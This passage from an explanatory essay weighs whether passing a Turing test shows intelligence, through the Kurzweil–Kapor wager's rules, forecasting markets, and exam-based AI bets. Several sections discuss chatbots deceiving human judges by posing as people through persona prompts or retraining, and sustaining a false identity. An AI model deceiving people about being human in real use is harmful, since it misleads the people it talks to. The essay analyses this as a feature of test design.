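4. Hasan and colleagues trained seven models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring conversations.

Keeping replies brief and casual carried by far the most weight. Typing errors, informal grammar and writing in lower case also counted in a witness's favour, and admitting ignorance helped a little. None of these traits requires much intelligence, and brief, casual replies make a lack of it easier to hide.

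Hasan and colleagues then asked 69 people to play a doctor and talk to two chatbots at a time, each pretending to be a patient. The participants said which one seemed more human and how sure they were. Here are the results for the one model that they tested with people, Qwen2.5-14B, along with its scores on two tests of emotional intelligence:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
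| Humanlikeness score in comparisons with other chatbots | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| EmoBench, understanding emotions | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| EmoBench, applying that understanding | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 54.7 | 52.3 |

People came to see the model as more humanlike, while its emotional intelligence stayed about the same, as one would expect if one can change without the other. Bigger models did not gain consistently more from the training, which also suggests that the two are separate. The smallest of the seven models, with 1 billion parameters, started with one of the better humanlikeness scores from the formula, even though it got almost nothing right on EmoBench's questions about understanding emotions.

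With only about 200 comparisons per model, luck could account for part of the gain. Participants compared chatbots with each other and knew that both were chatbots, so we don't know whether the training would help a model beat a real person. Hasan and colleagues say that the training didn't affect the models' overall performance, but they tested only emotional intelligence, not, for example, mathematics or general knowledge. Two of the smaller models also improved noticeably on EQ-Bench 3, so making conversation more humanlike may sometimes improve other abilities.

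Even so, a model's win rate may rise from one year to the next because its developers made it cleverer or just because they taught it to write shorter messages.

### The case for counting a pass

The strongest recent argument for treating a pass as evidence of intelligence uses it together with much harder tests. It comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that answers its own question with a yes. Its four authors are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones, although both have worked at UC San Diego.)

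According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, Chen and colleagues say that a system has general intelligence if it performs well in each of many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It needn't be perfect or able to do everything, because no person is. It also needn't work like a human brain or be superintelligent.

They then propose three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
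- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels. They think it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine, since hardly any human reaches it. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" we already have generally intelligent systems.

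This approach avoids many of the problems with relying on conversation alone. An olympiad tests mathematical skill that small talk would not reveal, and a machine can't use a persona to excuse a wrong proof. French's objection has much less force here, because a machine can win a gold medal without reasoning like a person. Chen and colleagues also reject the idea that a machine needs a body, pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

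*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which confuses the question. General intelligence comes in degrees, and a child has some of it, while many people use AGI to mean a machine that could do most human jobs. Someone can therefore accept that a language model has some general intelligence and still deny that AGI has arrived.

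In a March 2025 survey quoted in ZDNet Korea's summary of the comment, 76% of the AI researchers who answered thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Chen and colleagues attribute such disagreement partly to vague definitions and partly to fear and commercial interests. Vague definitions alone could explain much of it if the researchers had a more demanding idea of human-level AI in mind.

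Another objection is that AI progress isn't a climb towards human level and beyond. Umang Bhatt and his co-authors make this objection in a *Science* article, which Cambridge University's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) summarises in *Beyond the Turing Test*. They would ask instead whether a system has the right mixture of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. A system for reading X-rays and one for teaching children to read need different abilities, so knowing which ranks higher isn't very useful.

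The comparison with people is also limited because abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in a machine. When a person solves PhD-level physics problems, we can safely assume that they can also plan a journey or notice that a question makes no sense, and examinations for people rely on such assumptions. The same exam result could therefore justify a weaker conclusion about a machine. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring good results in many fields, which leaves fewer abilities to assume. But Leon Bergen himself told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose, and without one it's difficult to predict which abilities will occur together.

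A pass also adds rather little to their argument. If a system has already solved hard problems in several fields, learning that it can hold an adequate conversation should hardly change anyone's mind. Jones and Bergen argue more modestly that the test complements written exams because people can improvise questions and follow up on the answers, though this is an advantage only if the judges do so.

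A machine can reach the first level Chen and colleagues describe without passing as human. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA at passing for a person, but it could hold an adequate conversation. If a model fails Turing's game because it is too polite and knows the capital of Burkina Faso, its failure gives the judge no reason to think it unintelligent.

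## What would the outcome of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager show?

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They agreed on two-hour interviews, far longer than the chats in experiments so far, so the result could answer some complaints about five-minute tests. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

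### How a trial works

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules Kurzweil worked out with Kapor. Each trial has three judges and four candidates: one computer and three people, called foils.

1. Each judge interviews each candidate for two hours by text message, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
2. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
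3. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

The computer has to succeed at both the verdicts and the ranking. All four candidates may make up their life stories.

The judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, inside the body or outside it. A judge therefore couldn't paste the answers into a detection program, although such programs have been much better than people at recognising text from language models. Nor could a foil ask a chatbot for help. (Read literally, the definition might exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a computer, which by 2029 could make judges hard to find. Presumably it only matters what people do during the test.)

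A committee of three decides almost everything else, including who the judges are and what instructions they get. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone who does, and those two members choose a third person with a "middle ground" view. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. Kurzweil's argument for the test assumes a competent judge, and Kapor's assumes a smart one who is determined to expose the machine. But the rules require neither quality, so the bet may depend on whom the third member considers a suitable judge.

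### Only three verdicts

Two hours should make each verdict well informed, but there are only three of them in a trial. Suppose each judge independently has a probability *p* of calling the computer human. Exactly two judges can do so in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1−*p*), and all three do so with probability *p*³. The computer's chance of convincing at least two is therefore

3*p*²(1−*p*) + *p*³

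| Chance of convincing each judge | Chance of convincing at least two of three |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% |

The last row is what we should expect from a perfect imitator. A judge who knows that one of the four candidates is a machine, but can't tell which, will pick the wrong one three times in four.

A machine that 70% of judges would catch would still pass the verdict part of the test more than one time in five. Even if all three judges take the computer for a human, the share of similar judges who would do so could be as low as about 29%. By contrast, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate came from 254 games.

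The formula also assumes the judges' mistakes are independent. If all three always gave the same verdict, the chance of passing would be *p*, or 30% instead of 22% in the first row.

### A real person could fail the ranking

Here is an invented set of rankings:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
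| Computer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The computer beats foil C and ties with foil B. A tie counts, so it passes the ranking test, even though no judge ranked it the most human of the four.

If the judges can't tell the candidates apart, their rankings will be random. By symmetry, the computer would finish in the top two half the time if there were no ties. Ties count in its favour, which raises its chance to 9 in 16, or about 56%, across all possible rankings.

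If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the ranking is the harder requirement. A computer that passes it must have a median rank of at least 2, so at least two judges must have called it human. The computer's chance of passing the whole trial is therefore the same as its chance of passing the ranking, 56%.

A real person who secretly took the computer's place would have the same 56% chance of passing, and so would fail about 44% of the time, which is strange for a test of whether something can pass as human. A machine could beat 56% only by seeming more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did in its short games.

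The ranking offers some protection against a persona that excuses bad answers. A judge may forgive a boy with poor English for not knowing how many legs a camel has, but the program playing him must also seem at least as human as two of the three foils, who would presumably know the answer.

### Several chances to pass

A test session has at least three trials, and Kurzweil and Kapor did not say how the trials combine. It makes an enormous difference. The following figures assume three independent trials:

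| What counts as passing a session | Perfect imitator (56% per trial) | Weaker machine (20% per trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing any one trial | 92% | 49% |
| Passing at least two | 59% | 10% |
| Passing all three | 18% | 1% |

With the most generous rule, a rather poor machine passes about half the time. With the strictest, a perfect one usually fails.

Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before 2029 and choose the computer for it. A committee member who calls an early session has to find the money for it, and the foundation can refuse to run more than two before the final one. A single pass before the deadline wins the bet for Kurzweil, even if computers failed in earlier sessions.

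With three sessions, the weaker machine's chance of passing at least one session rises to 87% under the generous rule and 28% if it must pass two of the three trials in a session. The real figures would be less extreme, because a machine that fails once for a good reason will probably fail again. The committee should settle the rule before anyone sees a result. Otherwise Kurzweil's side and Kapor's side will each favour the rule that helps them win.

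### Kapor's argument from human experience

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) thought a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win a quiz show, since both depend on recalling facts. He thought conversation was different because people can talk to each other about having bodies, living in an environment, feeling emotions and being conscious of themselves. He argued that a computer has no such experiences, so a smart judge could expose it by asking about them.

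Kapor's most specific argument was about learning. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge by reading. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, perception and feelings is tacit, meaning they never put it into words, so it can't be found in books. He expected the problem to be what the computer "does not know and cannot know".

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called this Kapor's most compelling argument and agreed that most experience is not book learning. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies, and would learn by dealing with people and by watching others interact online.

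The results from language models are mostly evidence against Kapor's view on this point, though the models did not succeed in the way Kurzweil predicted. The models in the text experiments had no bodies, but with suitable prompts they passed as human in the 5- and 15-minute conversations that UC San Diego describes. Judges who asked about human experiences were particularly bad at telling the models from humans.

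Perhaps Kapor underestimated how much tacit knowledge gets into writing indirectly. Few people set out to explain what chopping an onion is like, but thousands have mentioned their stinging eyes while writing about something else. A model can learn from these mentions to talk about chopping onions without having chopped one. And if some piece of tacit knowledge makes no difference to anything people type, a judge can't use its absence to identify a machine in a typed interview.

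A judge could still test for knowledge that rarely comes up in ordinary writing but would affect the answer to an unusual question. For example, the judge could ask the candidates to hold their noses, close their mouths and hum, and then describe what happens. A person can't keep humming this way for more than a moment. This question is well known online, so a model would probably get it right, but a patient judge could invent dozens that aren't well known. Kapor had this sort of judge in mind, and we can learn little from short games full of small talk about how a model would do against one.

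Kapor also predicted that a machine that learned from a library would be like a savant, full of facts but easy to distinguish from an ordinary person. This was a fair description of the models given only basic instructions. A persona prompt hid much of the difference, at least in short games.

Kapor's point about consciousness was unlikely to decide the bet. Kurzweil replied that the test measures performance, so the machine only has to talk as a conscious being would.

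### Kurzweil's argument from technology

Kurzweil argued in *Bet 1* that engineers would have both the hardware and the software in time. For the hardware, he estimated how much computing a brain does:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 operations per second = 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second

Kurzweil expected ordinary silicon chips to reach his estimate of the brain's computing capacity before 2020, reasoning that computing power grows exponentially. The largest supercomputers comfortably reached it by then. It is much less certain whether they match a brain, since the estimate depends on what counts as an operation.

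Kurzweil expected the software to come from scientists working out how the brain operates, region by region, and copying its methods. He thought that within 20 to 25 years people would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. Kapor doubted that anyone knew enough to assume that thinking is just information processing. He noted that people once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to be abandoned too.

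Language models have made the dispute over whether brains are really like computers largely irrelevant to the bet. Their makers borrowed the general idea of a network of simple connected units from the brain, but they built the models by training such networks to predict text, not by scanning brains.

Kurzweil did better at predicting how machines would be educated. He wrote that once a machine had mastered basic language, it could expand its knowledge by rapidly reading all human literature and millions of websites. This is close to what happened, except that the models also learned language from the reading. He agreed with Kapor that hand-written rules, like those in 1980s expert systems, would not be enough, and he favored pattern recognition instead.

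A win for Kurzweil would support his date more than his reasons. If I bet that a friend will arrive by noon because of the new motorway, and she arrives at eleven by train, I win the bet but have no evidence that I was right about the motorway.

### Claims that a machine has already passed

When the organisers of the 2014 contest announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning. He called the announcement premature. He objected to the age and language of the program's persona, a boy, and thought five minutes gave a program a good chance of fooling naïve judges.

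Kurzweil also tried Goostman himself, asking how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. Goostman answered "not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It gave the same answer, word for word, when he asked about three boxes with two marbles in each. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that this was not the test he and Kapor had agreed on, and that he did not treat the bet as over.

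Kurzweil had predicted such announcements in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected knowledgeable people, probably including himself, to debunk the early ones. He also thought a machine would be able to pass long before everyone agreed that one had.

In a 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*), Kurzweil said he had expected about five years in which some people would claim that a machine had passed the test and others would not believe it. He thought this period had begun and that everyone would be convinced by 2029. He may turn out to be right, but disputed claims are weak evidence for his prediction. People were already making them in 2014, and they would probably keep making them whether or not machines were about to pass.

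### If nobody enters a good liar

A computer that tells the judges it is a computer will lose, however capable it is. Companies train their chatbots to do this, and *What's up with ChatGPT and the Turing Test?* gives this as a reason why ChatGPT can't take the test. One commenter on the prediction site Manifold argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules.

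This is too strong. GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt, not special training, to pose as a 19-year-old, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain a publicly released model such as Meta's Llama. But two hours is a long time to keep up a false identity. A model that readily gives a false age in a five-minute test may still admit what it is when a judge asks sincerely, or refuse to say something rude that a person would say without thinking. Preventing this would take real work, and the prize money would not pay for it because it goes to charity.

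Kapor could therefore win even if machines able to pass already exist. We can use invented figures to see how much this matters. We'll call a machine capable if it would usually pass when properly prepared, and assume we start out 80% confident that one will exist by 2029. If one exists and someone prepares and enters it, Kurzweil has an 80% chance of winning. If none exists, he has a 2% chance of winning by luck.

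| Chance that someone enters a capable machine | Confidence after Kapor wins | Confidence after Kurzweil wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 99% |
| 50% | 71% | 99% |

If any capable machine would certainly be entered, a win for Kapor is substantial evidence that none exists. If there is only a 50% chance that one would be entered, the same result should lower the probability that a capable machine exists only from 80% to 71%. A win for Kurzweil is strong evidence that one exists in both cases, provided an incapable machine really has only a 2% chance of passing. That figure would be unrealistic if the committee counted a pass in any one of nine trials.

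We would learn more from the transcripts than from the name of the winner. If the judges caught the machine because it declined to insult someone, Kapor would have won for a reason unrelated to bodies or feelings. If they caught it because its memories of childhood sounded false after an hour of questions, he would have been right about something important. The rules don't require judges to explain their verdicts, but the committee could easily ask them to.

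### What a pass would leave open

If Kurzweil won and the judges were smart, it would be hard to maintain Kapor's claim that a machine without human experiences can't fool a smart judge. Kurzweil would draw the stronger conclusion that the machine had fully human-level intelligence, because he holds that no simpler set of tricks could pass a properly designed test.

A two-hour interview would defeat many of the tricks that worked in the past, but judges could still spend it asking easy questions. Kurzweil's conclusion would be much more convincing if the judges had given the candidates unfamiliar problems and followed up on their answers.

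Kurzweil also argues that the machine has the harder job. The human foils can talk about their own lives, while the machine has to invent one and keep it consistent, which most people can't do well. He infers that the machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass. This seems to confuse being better at one task with being more intelligent. Novelists are better than most people at inventing lives, but we don't conclude that they are better at everything else.

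In the 2025 interview, Kurzweil defined AGI as the ability to do what an expert in every field can do, and said that his forecast for AGI was "actually the same prediction" as his forecast for the Turing test. But the test can't show that a machine has such expertise. Kurzweil described a friend who spent four days comparing two books, which a language model did in 40 seconds. The judges would recognize a machine that worked this fast, so, as Kurzweil said, it would have to appear less capable than it is. The judges would then see only as much ability as an ordinary person has.

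### The state of the bet

Nobody seems to have held or announced an official session yet. In April 2026, the bet's page on the Long Bets site listed no session or result. The rules refer to a final session in 2029, so there should be at least one test unless one of the men concedes first.

Kurzweil hasn't changed his date. He said in the 2025 interview that machines still needed to get better at keeping up a consistent personality, but that 2029 was now among the more conservative predictions. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported in May 2026 that he still held this view. He likes to recall that when experts met at Stanford to discuss his prediction, they thought it would take a century. (In 2014 he remembered their answer as hundreds of years, if ever.)

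Kapor seems to have said much less about the bet in public. His 2002 essay is still the best guide to his position, and he ended it by looking forward to comparing notes with Kurzweil in 2029.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict the outcome. By the end of October 2025, 525 had taken part, and their combined forecast was an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. Both figures are about a year old and do not reflect the 15-minute experiment that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026.

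Neither number is the probability that machines will be good enough by 2029. The Manifold question counts only an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, so no other Turing test can settle it. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that a capable machine will exist in time. If she ignores lucky passes, a forecast of 60% means she gives such a machine about a 63% chance of passing the official test, and a forecast of 85% means about 89%. Two people could therefore agree about AI and still differ by 25 percentage points on the bet, because one of them trusts the committee to find a machine that will lie.

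## Are other wagers and forecasting questions better evidence?

A wager can supply two kinds of evidence. The odds show what people believe about a claim, and the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins, turn the claim into a test. The test can be excellent even when the odds are uninformative. The odds can also mostly reflect what people think of the wording.

### What a stake adds

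A stake makes it expensive to claim more than you believe. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk because they thought he had misled the public about how far AI still had to go. Marcus wrote in a later post, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, that it was no wonder Musk hadn't taken his bet. But Musk's refusal is hard to interpret, because he is so rich that he might not bother with $500,000 even if he were sure of winning.

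Long delays also discourage people from betting. Suppose two people each set aside $1,000 for five years on an even bet, and the money could have earned 4% a year. Each gives up about $217 in interest, so neither should bet without being at least 61% sure of winning. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged this problem and offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts.

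The incentive is also weak if the sum is small or goes to charity no matter who wins, as in the 2029 wager. Reputation probably matters more to such bettors than money. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer says he is offering a bet because nobody takes scepticism seriously otherwise.

Even honest odds may not measure what people want to know. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) used the revenues of three companies as criteria because "crash" is vague. Remmelt thought he had about a one in four chance of winning. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, and most of that came from the possibility that one of the companies would collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, rather than from the possibility of a market crash.

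### Turing-style tests on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus earn points instead of money for accuracy. Three of the site's questions include a Turing-style test, and one of them, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), is only about such a test. The test must last at least two hours, and the judges and human witnesses must all be experts on AI and its weaknesses. Manifold's *AGI When?* copies the Metaculus requirement that they all be "trying to ensure that the AI does not pass the test".

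The pass mark is lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if at least half of the judges pick a person as the most likely machine. Judges guessing at random would identify the machine one time in six, but it could still pass if they identified it half the time. In October 2025, the median forecast for a pass was May 2029.

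"Weakly general AI" requires more than conversation. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when a single system will meet several criteria. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the grander name for much the same thing and listed four:

- reliably passing a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize"
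- scoring at least 90% on questions like Winograd's about the parade permit
- doing as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT's mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The "first general AI system" must do harder things, some of them physical. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria, which include a two-hour conversational test with text, images and audio. Organisers must tell the judges to ask "interesting and difficult questions, designed to advantage human participants". The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car using a robot body, and average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields.

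Including other tasks makes a forecasting question more informative about general ability, but less informative about conversation. For example, the question would stay open if a machine passed the two-hour test but couldn't build the car.

### Did conversation delay "weakly general AI"?

Forecasters once expected weakly general AI around 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes how the median came forward to October 2042 and then, about a year later, to January 2026. More recently it moved back again:

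| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 2026, some time after mid-March | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row comes from an undated list on Metaculus. The list is probably from after July, because the forecast for general AI was almost the same in March and July. If so, forecasters have already reversed much of the delay.

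Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved back by 16 months, even though AI was improving quickly on other measures. Some of this shift comes simply from time passing. If you think a bus is equally likely to come at any moment, your best guess of its arrival time moves back a minute for every minute you wait. About 11 months passed between the two forecasts, so about five months of the shift need another explanation.

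Something in the weaker question's criteria may have caused the delay. General pessimism about AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because the forecast date for general AI moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026.

A 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, argues that the conversational clause is the hardest of the four clauses because judges can find a program's weak point and keep attacking it. In the 2018 Loebner Prize finals, each program faced four judges, who had 25 minutes to question it and a human witness. A program had to fool half of the judges to win the silver medal.

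The post also points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges had to guess, the program would fool at least two of them only 69% of the time, so it's unclear what "reliably" passing such a test could mean.

Other people point to different clauses. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a single system. According to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought GPT-4.5 had already met the conversational clause, leaving only the Atari game. That seems generous, since GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute tests with untrained judges. The SAT clause may also be hard to judge, because AI companies rarely disclose exactly what is in their training data.

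The comments therefore don't show that conversation caused the delay. Any delay it did cause may have come from the difficulty of finding someone to run the test. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous". The early rules for weakly general AI allowed for the lack of a test by accepting a credible statement from a system's developers instead of a demonstration, but a company would still have to be willing to announce that its product could reliably pose as a person. If people disagreed about whether a system qualified, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would vote.

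A market that depends entirely on such a test shows the problem more clearly. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader sold his shares because somebody would have to bother to hold the test and build a leading model willing to deceive the judges. He thought this could delay the result by years for reasons that had nothing to do with AGI. The market's expected year was 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in Manifold's May figures. It's hard to think of anything AI did in those two months that would justify another ten years. (The figure is an average, so a few bets on the latest available years can move it a long way.)

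### How soon would general AI follow?

Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how long it would take to get from passing a Loebner-type test to AGI. The median forecast in October 2025 was 1.33 years. Forecasters who believe this must either see the test as a very late sign that AGI is approaching or think that progress will be extremely fast by the time the test is passed.

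This is hard to reconcile with the other forecasts. A weakly general system has to pass the Loebner-type test, so the test must be passed by the time weakly general AI arrives. Yet in the same month, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was more than five years before the median for the first general system. Perhaps the forecasters had different definitions of AGI in mind.

Only 41 people had answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,800 for the question about general AI. The gap question also opened in May 2020, when it was more reasonable to assume that anything able to get through a long conversation would be close to human-level at everything else. The 1.33-year figure is better evidence of how some people regarded the test than of how soon AGI would follow it.

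People disagree even about the value of a much harder test. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader thought it unlikely that anything short of AGI could pass a long, informed, adversarial test. Another called the test useless, because many people would fail if the judges seriously suspected them of being machines.

### Caplan and Barnett's exams

Another way to bet on AI is to give it work to do and mark the result. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would do well in his university exams by 30 January 2029. (Barnett also wrote the Metaculus question about the long, informed, adversarial test.) Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

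1. Barnett chooses an AI, which takes Caplan's six most recent midterm exams once each.
2. Caplan marks the answers on the same scale as his students'.
3. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets at least an A− in five of the six. Otherwise Caplan does.
4. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one.

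Barnett paid his $500 in advance. ChatGPT had just received a D, and Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. One of his readers replied that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that changes the world.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He suspected that his blog post had got into its training data, though knowledgeable friends said it hadn't. A new midterm in autumn 2023 was a better check. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 74 out of 90, and the cutoff for an A was 50.

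Neither man seems to have announced a settlement yet. Two A's don't win the bet, because Barnett needs five out of six:

| Chance of an A in each exam | Chance of at least five A's |
|---|---|
| 80% | 66% |
| 95% | 97% |

Still, Barnett can choose the best AI available and wait until almost 2029, so he looks very likely to win. A win would show that an AI can answer Caplan's questions well enough to satisfy a sceptical expert who knows he is marking a machine. A conversational wager can't show this, because its judges may never ask about economics and may take a good answer as a sign that they are talking to a machine.

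An exam also gives a mark, so Caplan could see GPT-4 improve long before the bet's deadline. But, as another reader objected, doing well in exams may have little to do with the skills people need at work.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a much broader bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by then. Four are things they might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two need expert ability: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are much harder:

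- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage would lose unless AI could do at least two of the four hardest tasks, even if it could do all six of the easier ones. The two men later clarified the mathematics task, which now requires success on all 20 papers. A system with a 95% chance of getting each paper right would have only about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

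If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. A bettor who cared only about the money would need at least a 91% chance of winning to take Brundage's side, but only 9% to take Marcus's. Readers can therefore infer a lot about Brundage's confidence from the bet but almost nothing about Marcus's, and the announcement warns them not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each also promised to donate the same amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

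In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. They may have been too confident. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had usually expected too little. This doesn't tell us whether AI will write a Pulitzer-calibre novel by the end of 2027, though. The deadline is more than a year away, and the bet seems to be unresolved.

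Marcus and Brundage avoided one weakness of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager by having judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage therefore can't lose just because no company wanted to build a system that writes obituaries. However, the judges may have to guess what a system could have done, as well as decide what counts as "Nobel-caliber". Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges together, and the judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

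They also agreed in advance that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general ability. A list of which tasks AI could do would be useful even to someone who rejected that conclusion. If AI can write sound legal briefs but not good novels, lawyers should care whoever wins the bet. They would learn much less from it about whether a stranger emailing them is human, since an AI could do all ten tasks and still admit to being an AI when asked.

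## Can human-judged conversation track progress over time?

A measure of progress in AI needs three properties: scores must rise with ability, the scale must leave room above the best current system, and scores from different years must be comparable. Turing-style tests met these requirements tolerably well while machines were clearly worse than people at seeming human, but they do so badly now that some machines pass.

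### Do scores rise with ability?

For a few years, better language models usually scored higher on these tests. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test with one witness per game. Judges called GPT-3.5 human in 20% of games and GPT-4, with its best prompt, in 49.7%, compared with 66% for real people. In the two-party test that followed, GPT-4 reached 54% and GPT-4o 77%.

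The lowest scores matched ability less well. ELIZA scored 22% in the 2023 test, slightly more than GPT-3.5, which could write essays and simple programs. A much more capable system can therefore score no higher than a simple one. Prompting also affects the score. GPT-4.5's doubled when it received a persona prompt, although the model's ability had not changed.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models more carefully. The researchers collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. Each of 3,824 human judges then read one story with two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and was asked to pick out either the person's or the model's. The researchers used only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify the model by its mistakes. In the first two rows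 of the table, 0 means judges did no better than guessing, and higher numbers mean better judging.

| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the machine's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Statistical formula using 12 features of the text | 98% correct | 92.5% correct |

People found GPT-5 much harder to detect, although nobody had told it to imitate a human. Yet GPT-4 had already answered 119 of 120 questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered all 120. The models were almost equally good at the task, so the change came mainly from how their answers read. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 in other ways, which means the score did move in the right direction, but nobody could have used it to work out how much more capable. (These were single written answers, and different people wrote the human ones for each model, so a live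 conversation might give a different result.)

### The scale stops at 50%

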